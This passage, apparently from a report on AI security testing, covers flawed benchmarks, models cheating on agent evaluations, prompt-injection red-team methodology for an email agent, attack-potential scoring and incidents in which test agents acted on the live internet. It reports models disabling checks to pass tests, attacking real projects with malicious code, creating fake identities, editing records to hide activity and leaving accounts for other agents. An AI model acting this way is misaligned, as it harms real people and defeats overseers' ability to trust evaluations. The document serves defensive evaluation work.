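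OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the solutions should struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. Flawed tasks make contamination worse because a model that remembers the original solution can pass tests that reject other correct solutions.

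OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Over eight months, the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

These two benchmarks are not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7%. The share was highest in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%. These figures are rough. In a check on three benchmarks, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings closely matched flaws that people had identified, though some of the others may have been real flaws that people had missed.

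### Models that cheat on agent evaluations

An agent can adapt during the test itself because it has tools. In December 2025, NIST published CAISI's account of models cheating in CAISI's past evaluations. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not it breaks an explicit rule. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits the automatic scoring.

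| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Runs in which cheating led to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that tests passed | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
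| CVE-Bench (finding and using software flaws) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The percentages are small, but they are lower bounds, and 4.8% could change the order of two closely matched models. Cheating also puts models that keep to the intent of the task at a disadvantage. CAISI's background page cites a larger effect from the company Scale AI, which found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%.

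CAISI could not read every transcript, so it used AI reviewers. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models review each transcript alongside the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each model gives a confidence score, and CAISI averages the scores.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out several remedies:

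- Evaluators can restrict internet access. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in security tests it allows agents to install software and visit approved sites.
- They can remove leaked solutions from the test environment, stop agents from editing files used in scoring, and add checks that the agent can't see.
- They can state the rules precisely and fail any run that breaks them. One of CAISI's old rules barred agents from looking up any further information, which ruled out reading the target's source code, as a human researcher would.
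- Benchmark designers can publish the conditions for a valid run. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

Restrictions can make a test less realistic. An agent that will have internet access once deployed may look less capable, or less dangerous, when tested without it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat as well as successes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get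 into AISI's own systems.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand, which takes time, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

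Evaluators can measure a model's tendency to cheat by giving it tasks that have no legitimate solution, so any pass must involve cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built unsolvable versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating among the five models it studied, and suspects that training details matter more.

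### Attacking the benchmark before using it

Transcript review finds cheating only after it has happened, but benchmark designers can attack their own scoring system before release. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It must run the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

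BenchJack found working exploits for all ten popular agent benchmarks it examined, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. It also listed 219 flaws, of which the most serious were a few basic ones, especially letting the agent and the scoring program share an environment and trusting output that the agent could alter. These results show that high scores are possible without any ability, but not that published scores were obtained this way.

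A repaired benchmark needs to be retested with an adaptive attacker. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploit almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Patching individual flaws was not enough where the agent being tested ran together with the scoring program, and the designers would have to separate the two.

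Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a stronger attacker might still find some.

### When the auditor tests a different model

A well-designed test is of little use if the developer gives the auditor one model and customers another. Online services make this easy, because the auditor sees only the answers and the provider can send requests from different accounts to different models. Singh and colleagues note that even on Chatbot Arena there was no guarantee that the ranked version was the one the company offered to the public.

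Most research on substitution concerns a related fraud, in which customers pay for one model and get a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) requires a good check to have few false alarms, miss few substitutions and keep working when the provider takes countermeasures. A safety auditor needs a check with the same properties, but uses it to compare the model that was tested with the model in use.

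Deployment sampling is the closest equivalent of an on-road emissions test. The auditor buys the service through ordinary customer accounts and repeats part of the audit without warning. A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a different model for only some of the answers, a case that *API-TAIL* (2026) considers. If the provider replaces 5% of answers at random, any average difference between the two models shrinks to a twentieth of its size in the auditor's sample, and the auditor needs roughly 400 times as many samples to detect it as for complete substitution.

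Tests of model identity statistically compare a service's answers with those of a reference model, such as the one an auditor examined. *AgentProv* (2026) cites earlier work that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their answers followed a different pattern. This doesn't prove that the 11 providers were dishonest, since a compressed copy of a model can also answer differently. *AgentProv* also found that text-based tests can wrongly indicate a substitution when a provider has only given the model different standing instructions. Its own method compares which tools an agent chooses in set situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

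Even a fairly strict identity test can produce false accusations. *API-TAIL* allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for each honest provider. At that rate, an auditor checking 31 honest services would flag about three of them on average, so a flag should lead to an investigation before any penalty. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that dishonest providers can also adapt, by changing the prompts or editing the answers to hide differences between models.

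Auditors would have firmer evidence that customers are using the model that was tested if they could do more than ask it questions. An auditor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files during the audit and compare it with the files on the servers that customers use. The auditor would also have to record the standing instructions, filters and tools, since changing these can make the same model behave very differently. Even an exact match does not guarantee the same behaviour, because some models recognise tests, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

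## How to run and score a test against an attacker

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads its customers' email, summarises it and sends replies. The agent can open every message in a customer's mailbox, and anyone who knows the customer's address can send a message there. The company wants to claim that the agent will not send private data to outsiders. Testing that claim takes ten steps, and the company should settle the first seven before anyone attacks the agent.

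1. State the security claim. An outsider who can only send email to the mailbox cannot make the agent send private data to an address that the customer has not approved.
2. Write the threat model. The attacker wants a particular record, such as a bank statement. They can send messages with attachments, know which product the customer uses and can practise on their own copy, but they have no password and no accomplice inside.
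3. Fix the attack budget. Four testers get 80 hours each, $5,000 in total for AI models and other tools, and up to 100 messages to each test mailbox.
4. Choose the attackers. Two have experience of hijacking agents, one tests ordinary email systems, and one runs an automated attacker. None of them helped to build the agent.
5. Let them adapt. The testers know which defences are on, see what the agent does with each message and can change their methods whenever they like.
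6. Define success. An attack succeeds if any of 50 planted records, or a recognisable part of one, leaves the mailbox for an unapproved address.
7. Set a stopping rule. The test ends when the hours run out, however many attacks have succeeded by then. It stops early only if something reaches a real person.
8. Report. The report covers every attempt, including the failures, and gives the exact version and settings of the agent.
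9. Repair. The developer fixes the weakness behind each successful attack, since blocking one message leaves its variants working.
10. Retest. The testers replay the old attacks, then get fresh hours to look for new ones.

### Choices that change the result

The threat model in step 2 uses Vassilev and colleagues' headings for classifying attackers: goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. Small details under these headings affect what a result means. In the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers controlled one fixed part of one document and had a single turn, so they couldn't send a second message based on the agent's reply. Someone attacking a mailbox can send follow-up messages, so if the company's testers can't, its claim has to exclude attacks that unfold over several messages.

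The budget in step 3 has a precedent in the European standard EN 17640. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task needs, so that a laboratory can plan the time. A fixed budget makes products easier to compare, but real attackers can keep going after the time runs out, so the claim has to include the budget.

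A successful attack is hard to define. For example, a program that searches outgoing mail for exact copies of the planted records will miss a record that the agent has paraphrased. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in 32 of their 41 scenarios. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the reply hid the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion, a threshold the organisers based on earlier competitions. A lower threshold would have produced more successes, so testers should set it before they see any results.

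Testers should also decide what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could see the agent's response to an attack before choosing whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their roughly 272,000 attempts, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

Without a stopping rule, a supplier can keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose a supplier runs attacks in batches of 50 and stops at the first batch in which none succeeds. If attacks succeed 2% of the time, a batch has a 36% chance of containing no successful attacks, and a supplier prepared to run five batches has about a 90% chance of getting such a batch to publish. Similarly, if the first round of testing took 320 hours and the retest took 20, the retest may find no successful attacks only because the testers had less time.

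### Scoring how hard an attack is

A list of hours, skills and tools describes one attack well but makes it hard to compare with another. Common Criteria combines them into a single score, the attack potential. The evaluation methodology of Common Criteria (2022) adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; longer 19 |
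| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (how much access the attack needs) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluator scores each attack that worked and compares the total with the levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5:

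| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose one of the email testers gets a record out of the mailbox after three weeks' work, including a few hours of access to the agent. The tester is proficient and uses public information and ordinary software. The attack scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 0 for equipment, a total of 8, so the agent fails at every level. If the only working attack had required two months (7), an expert (6), restricted design documents (3), two weeks of access (4) and ordinary software (0), it would have scored 20, and the agent could still have met AVA_VAN.4.

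The easiest successful attack determines the rating, however many others failed, so the rating reflects the worst case, unlike an average success rate. Common Criteria also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may together justify a lower rating. In the email agent, for example, one flaw might let an attacker choose which record the agent opens, and another might let them choose where it sends its reply.

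Evaluators can disagree about how many points to assign. Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal with a code of at least four digits that allows 60 guesses an hour. An attacker would need about 42 hours on average, and Common Criteria scores the attack at 1. But an evaluator who classed the access as "moderate" because 42 hours is more than a day would score it at 5. Common Criteria also describes a score of 1 as too low to count as Basic, although its own table classes all scores from 0 to 9 as Basic. These discrepancies don't matter for a terminal so easy to break into, but a difference of four points could decide the result for a product near a boundary.

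According to Common Criteria, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts them to one type of hardware, and smartcard evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, show that a smartcard attack gets 6 points if it takes more than four months to find and 10 if it takes that long each time it is repeated.

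That separation would suit AI agents. A hijacking email might take an expert two months to write and a second to send to a thousand mailboxes. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". A single total that includes the two months of development makes such an attack look difficult, even though reaching each victim after the first takes the attacker almost no effort.

### Reporting the worst type of attack

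Biometric testing offers a way to report success rates without letting easy tests dilute hard ones. A face or fingerprint reader has to reject what specialists call presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph or a silicone finger. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these defences, has testers group fakes by how people make them and calculate a separate error rate for each type. For type $s$, the attack presentation classification error rate is

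$$\text{APCER}_s=\frac{\text{fakes of type }s\text{ that the system accepts as genuine}}{\text{all fakes of type }s\text{ in the test}}.$$

The figure for a given level of attack potential is the highest of these rates, $\max_s \text{APCER}_s$.

Suppose a laboratory tests a face recognition system with 900 printed photographs and 100 masks. The system rejects every photograph but accepts 50 of the masks, so its average error rate is 5%. The laboratory could cut that average to 2.6% by adding another 900 photographs that the system also rejects. The error rate for masks, the highest for any attack type, would still be 50%, and that is the rate that matters to anyone facing an attacker with a mask.

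Testers also report how often the system rejects genuine users. The equivalent for the email agent is the share of ordinary messages it handles correctly with the same defences on.

The company could divide its results by where the attacker puts the instructions, such as the text of a message, an attachment or a calendar invitation. It would need enough attempts of each type. If all 20 attempts with attachments failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If 20 types each had a true success rate of 5% and got 20 attempts, the worst of them would probably show 15% or more by luck alone. Testers can check a bad result by making new attempts of the same type. They must also choose the types sensibly, since a broad type called "attachments" can hide one dangerous file format among many harmless ones.

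### What 300 failures prove

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the email agent and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

The limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ failed attacks. Some testers instead use the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is 1.2% here. The 2.6% limit for Saban's 140 failed attacks on web-browsing agents comes from such an interval.

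A 1% success rate may sound low, but an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Testers would need about 5,840 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that an attacker who gets 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. Limiting how many messages a stranger can send to the agent may improve a company's security for less money than it would take to prove such a low rate.

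All of this assumes independence, which attack tests rarely have. Imagine 100 scenarios, each with a different mailbox and task. One always breaks and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of success, because repetition changes nothing. An attacker who can try all 100 scenarios once is certain to succeed. In general, if scenario $j$ breaks with probability $q_j$ on each independent attempt, and $\bar q$ is the average over $m$ scenarios, then

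$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-q_j)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar q)^k.$$

The left side is the true chance of success within $k$ attempts at a random scenario. The right side is the estimate a tester gets by treating every scenario as average. Published success rates have fallen well below that estimate. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts, whereas independent attempts at a constant 4.7% would have given 99%. In CAISI's agent-hijacking study, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts, not to the almost 100% that the right side gives, evidently because some tasks were easy to attack and others almost never gave way.

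The same problem weakens a result with no successful attacks. If the 300 failed attacks came from 10 scenarios with 30 attempts each, and every scenario either always breaks or never does, the testers have made only 10 observations. The upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios is then 26%.

An adaptive attacker also violates the assumption that attempts are independent, because the tester learns from each failure and the 300th attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. One solution is to count each campaign as a single observation. If ten comparable teams worked separately for two weeks each and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would again be 26%. Few companies will pay for ten teams, so a red-team report should usually describe the result carefully without giving a percentage.

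The bound also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. If all 300 attempts put their instructions in the text of a message, the success rate for instructions in attachments could still be 100%, and testing another 10,000 text messages would not rule that out.

### Choosing what to measure

No single number measures all this, so a report should give several. Suppose the testers make 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios. No attempt works in 16 of the scenarios, one works in each of three others, and 20 work in the last. The first success takes nine hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, plus $50 for the use of an AI model.

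| Measure | Result | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 2.3% | Comparing products under the same attacks | Careless attempts lower it |
| Success within 10 attempts | 8.0% | Judging an attacker with limited tries | The choice of 10 may not fit the real product |
| Scenarios broken | 4 of 20 | Showing how much of the product is exposed | It rises with the number of attempts |
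| Expert hours to first success | 9 | Judging who could manage the attack | It depends on the expert and the tools |
| Money to first success | $1,400 | Comparing the cost with what a thief would gain | It omits the savings from reusing an attack |

The second row comes from the data for each scenario. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a success is

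$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Averaging this over the 20 scenarios gives 8.0%. Someone who knew only the overall rate of 2.3% and assumed independence would have calculated 21%.

If nobody succeeds, the hours and money spent are only lower limits on the effort those testers would have needed. Another tester might think of an attack on the first morning, so "no success in 320 hours" does not mean that an attack takes more than 320 hours.

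Published figures on the effort behind attacks are incomplete. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had $40,000 in prizes, which is less than $5 per successful attack. This shows that a sponsor can collect thousands of working attacks for little money, but it is not an estimate of what an attack costs, because most of the participants' work was unpaid. By contrast, exploiting the flaw that Roche found in YubiKey tokens took about €10,000 of equipment. Expert hours would be the most useful figure for many buyers, but reports of agent tests seldom include them.

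### When the attacker is a machine

The Common Criteria table measures time and skill in human terms, and capable AI attackers reduce both. The email attack that needed an expert for two months scored 20. If a new public AI model lets a proficient person find the same attack within a week, time falls from 7 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3. Restricted knowledge and moderate access still score 3 and 4, so the total drops to 11. With no change to its code, an agent that could meet AVA_VAN.4 now meets only AVA_VAN.2.

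Common Criteria partly covers this by stating that equipment and expertise can substitute for time, and that freely distributed attack tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. An evaluator could therefore treat an AI model as equipment. A model that anyone can use would be standard and score 0, while a model available only to approved organisations might be bespoke and score 7. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way because it could find and exploit security flaws. An attack that needs such a model would lose those 7 points as soon as somebody released an equally capable one to the public.

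Elapsed time is a bigger difficulty, because a thousand copies of a model can do far more work in an afternoon than one person can. In another incident in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions. At one action a minute, a person would need about 290 hours to do the same number.

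OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human competitors by a wide margin in a replica of the hijacking competition, which suggests that human effort is already a poor guide to how difficult some attacks on agents are. Evaluators could keep the five factors but record which AI models the testers used, how many copies ran, what they cost and how much human help they needed. They should also date the score and recalculate it when a much stronger model becomes available. The factors for knowledge and access will probably remain more reliable than the others, since even a very capable attacker cannot use a mailbox it cannot reach.

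### Keeping the test from harming anyone

An AI attacker can also do harm during the test. In July 2026, the UK's AISI was measuring the hacking ability of seven models by having them search simulated networks for a protected piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs covered by UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

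In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the submission, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

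To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 had not escaped from anything. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security staff spotted unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They stopped the runs within about an hour.

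The runs in this incident were also not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same task and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the usual confidence interval around that figure would be wrong because some runs influenced others.

Anthropic later replayed the main run from a particular point in its transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only once the model has reached that point, and the rate in fresh runs could be much lower. Such replays are an efficient way to study a rare failure or check a repair, but a report should not present their results as the rate in ordinary use.

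Testers cannot rely on a model to recognise when its targets are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications, Mythos 5 often decided for invalid reasons that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

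A test can also reach real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models believed they had no internet access because their instructions said so, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. SC Media reports that in a test of an OpenAI model, the made-up name of a target happened to match a real website, and the model attacked it.

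UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its hacking tests. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI goes further on training, which it thinks should take place without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of its containment, and it monitors models because it no longer trusts isolation alone.

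Three US agencies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* refers to CAISI by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopted after an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If testers hijack the email agent and it leaks a planted record, the test has worked as intended, but it is a control incident if their automated attacker starts writing to real people.

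For the email test, these lessons translate into fairly simple precautions:

- The testers fill the mailboxes with invented people and records, and use addresses that cannot belong to anyone. Outgoing mail goes to a server that records it and delivers nothing.
- The agent and any automated attacker can reach only a short list of approved systems, through a gateway that the testers monitor. Before the test, somebody tries to get past it.
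- Each run starts in a new environment with new accounts, which the testers destroy afterwards. This also keeps the runs closer to independent.
- A monitor that the agents cannot alter watches every run and can stop it.
- The testers keep the settings and logs, so that if they discover a configuration error months later, they can tell which runs it affected.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a further condition that operators should use AI systems as red-teamers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A tester who can't guarantee this should use people or a less capable attacker, and should disclose in the test report that the product was not tested against the strongest attackers available.

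### Writing the claim

After the test, the company will be tempted to write that its agent "resists prompt injection". The evidence supports something much narrower, tied to one version, one group of attackers and one budget. The claim also needs an expiry date, because security evaluations of AI are, as CAISI puts it, "a continuously moving target". If the email agent came through its retest without a leak, the company could write:

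> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, four independent testers tried to make version 3.2 of the agent, with its standard settings, send any of 50 planted records to an unapproved address. They could send it up to 100 emails per mailbox, with or without attachments. They had 320 hours, $5,000 of tools including public AI models, full knowledge of the defences and freedom to adapt their attacks, but they did not succeed. We did not test attackers with a password, inside help or a larger budget. We will repeat the test after any major change to the agent or to publicly available attack tools, and by 13 May 2027 at the latest.

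## How to attack the text of a standard

Many products can conform to the same standard, so one gap in its text can allow hundreds of insecure products. Reviewers can look for gaps before anyone has built a product by asking whether a product could satisfy every clause and still fall to an attacker the standard is meant to stop. If it could, the text needs to be fixed, even if the products already on the market are good.

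In symbols, let $C(S)$ be the set of designs that comply with a standard $S$, and let $p_{\mathrm{adv}}(d,B)$ be the chance that the best permitted attack within budget $B$ defeats design $d$. The standard is only as strong as the worst design it allows:

$$W(S,B)=\max_{d\in C(S)}p_{\mathrm{adv}}(d,B).$$

If attackers can defeat one compliant design nine times in ten, $W$ is at least 0.9. If reviewers can't think of such a design, that is only weak evidence that none exists, as with any failed attack. Adding a requirement can only remove designs from $C(S)$, so it can never raise $W$, but it may remove secure designs along with insecure ones.

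### Complying to the letter

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) found that following security standards word for word can leave real organisations exposed, so flaws in a standard's text matter even if no sensible company would build the worst design it allows. Six researchers audited three US standards, which protect federal tax information, payment card data and the electric grid. At least three of them read each standard line by line, assuming an organisation that complied perfectly. They logged every control that could weaken security if followed as written, and dropped any finding they could not all agree on.

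That left 148 issues. Four experts who worked with the standards assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. The researchers had favoured high-risk issues when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the rest.

NIST has insisted that nobody should use such documents as checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors do that. A literal reading is therefore a fair test of the text. Stevens and colleagues also mention the retailer Target, which auditors certified under the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. That alone doesn't show the standard was at fault, since a company can pass an audit and then let its security slip.

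The law can give companies a reason to do only what a standard's text requires. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A business with that protection has less reason to pay for anything the framework leaves out.

### Five steps, worked on one clause

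A committee can attack its own draft in five steps:

1. List the assets that the standard should protect and the attackers it should stop.
2. Map the clauses to attacks, noting which clause should stop each attack and which attacks no clause covers.
3. Build the cheapest design that complies but is insecure. A detailed description may be enough at first.
4. Have other people attack it.
5. Revise the clause, then go back to step 3.

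Suppose the committee is drafting a standard for products like the email agent tested earlier, and one clause reads, "The agent shall filter malicious instructions." The assets are the customer's private records and the ability to send mail in the customer's name. The attacker is again an outsider who can only send messages.

The clause ought to stop malicious instructions wherever the attacker puts them, but it doesn't mention attachments or calendar invitations. Stevens and colleagues sorted the faults they found by root cause, and their four categories help to show what else is wrong with it:

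- **Ambiguous specification.** Readers can interpret "malicious" differently. A request to forward a bank statement is ordinary if it comes from the customer and an attack if it comes from a stranger, though the words may be identical.
- **Under-defined process.** The clause leaves out which inputs the agent must filter, how well the filter must work and who keeps it up to date.
- **Unenforceable control.** If the clause means that the agent must catch every malicious instruction, probably no supplier can comply.
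- **Data vulnerability.** If the filter misses one instruction, the agent may send a private record to the attacker, and no other clause stands in the way.

The easiest way to comply is to write a short program that compares each message with 50 published attacks and deletes any exact copy. A programmer could write it in an afternoon. An assessor who sends the agent those 50 attacks will see the program delete them all.

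Some committee members will say that the design does not comply. The committee can settle the argument by giving the design to an experienced assessor without explaining why it was built. If the assessor passes it, a supplier could sell it with a certificate. If two assessors disagree, the clause is ambiguous.

The testers in step 4 should be people who did not draft the clause, because drafters know what they meant and tend to read that meaning into it. They need a stated attack budget, as in any other attack test, though they would probably need only minutes against this design. The table shows how several rounds of revision might go.

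| Version of the clause | Cheapest compliant design | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shall filter malicious instructions. | Deletes exact copies of 50 published attacks | Reworded attacks get through |
| The agent shall resist at least 99% of the attacks in a published test set. | Uses a model trained on that test set | New attacks may work as often as before |
| The agent shall not send private data to an address that the customer has not approved. | Treats everyone who has ever emailed the customer as approved | The attacker has already sent an email |
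| As above, and the customer must confirm each address on a screen that the agent cannot alter. Software outside the language model shall enforce the rule on every route by which data can leave. | Asks for confirmation so often that customers stop reading | Some customers confirm the attacker's address |

The third version makes the biggest improvement because it states the result the committee wants instead of prescribing a filter. Testers can check that result by seeing where the data went, without deciding whether an instruction was malicious. The fourth version closes the loophole in the word "approved" and no longer relies on the model to obey the rule. Its remaining weakness is how people respond to the confirmation screen, which the committee would need to test on ordinary customers.

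An agent that never sends anything complies with the last two versions, so the standard also needs to require that the agent be useful for ordinary tasks. These versions protect only confidentiality, so an attacker might still make the agent delete messages or write a misleading summary. Step 2 should have shown that no clause covers those attacks.

The committee can reasonably stop revising the standard when the cheapest compliant design costs about as much as a secure one, because suppliers then save little by building an insecure one.

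### Testers who also judged the framework

The two-day exercise that followed the ARIA pilot took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a security conference. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the red teamers had to attack AI products and also judge how useful NIST AI 600-1 was for evaluating the risks. This document, the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks of generative AI and suggests actions against them.

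The Decoder lists the targets as Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Kennedy and colleagues describe them as office software that used generative AI for tasks such as producing video from text and reasoning over documents.

The red teamers worked in two teams through a dedicated testing interface. They tried to make each product behave in ways covered by six risk categories from an established list of AI risks. They then assessed how useful the list had been for each product and category. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the six categories. According to The Decoder, the misuse that testers looked for included disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools.

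According to The Decoder, some of the 139 successful attacks got products to give information about joining terrorist groups, disclose personal data, or help with cyberattacks. Without the number of attempts or a breakdown by product, the total can't show which product was weakest or how hard any of them was to break.

The testers also reportedly found some of the categories in AI 600-1 too vague to be useful in practice. This is a criticism of the document itself, unlike the 139 findings, which are about the products. If two testers would file the same output under different headings, or one would not count it at all, nobody can compare products by counting violations. The criticism doesn't show that a design can comply with the document and still be insecure, because AI 600-1 sets no requirements that a product could meet.

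NIST could have used the testers' comments to rewrite those categories, but the report stayed unpublished. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for this kind of red teaming. It also called for changes to NIST's framework, including the removal of terms such as "misinformation", though removing terms would not clarify the remaining categories.

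The design is still worth copying. People who have just spent two days applying a document to real products know which definitions didn't work, and asking them takes little extra effort.

### Scoring gaps from a desk

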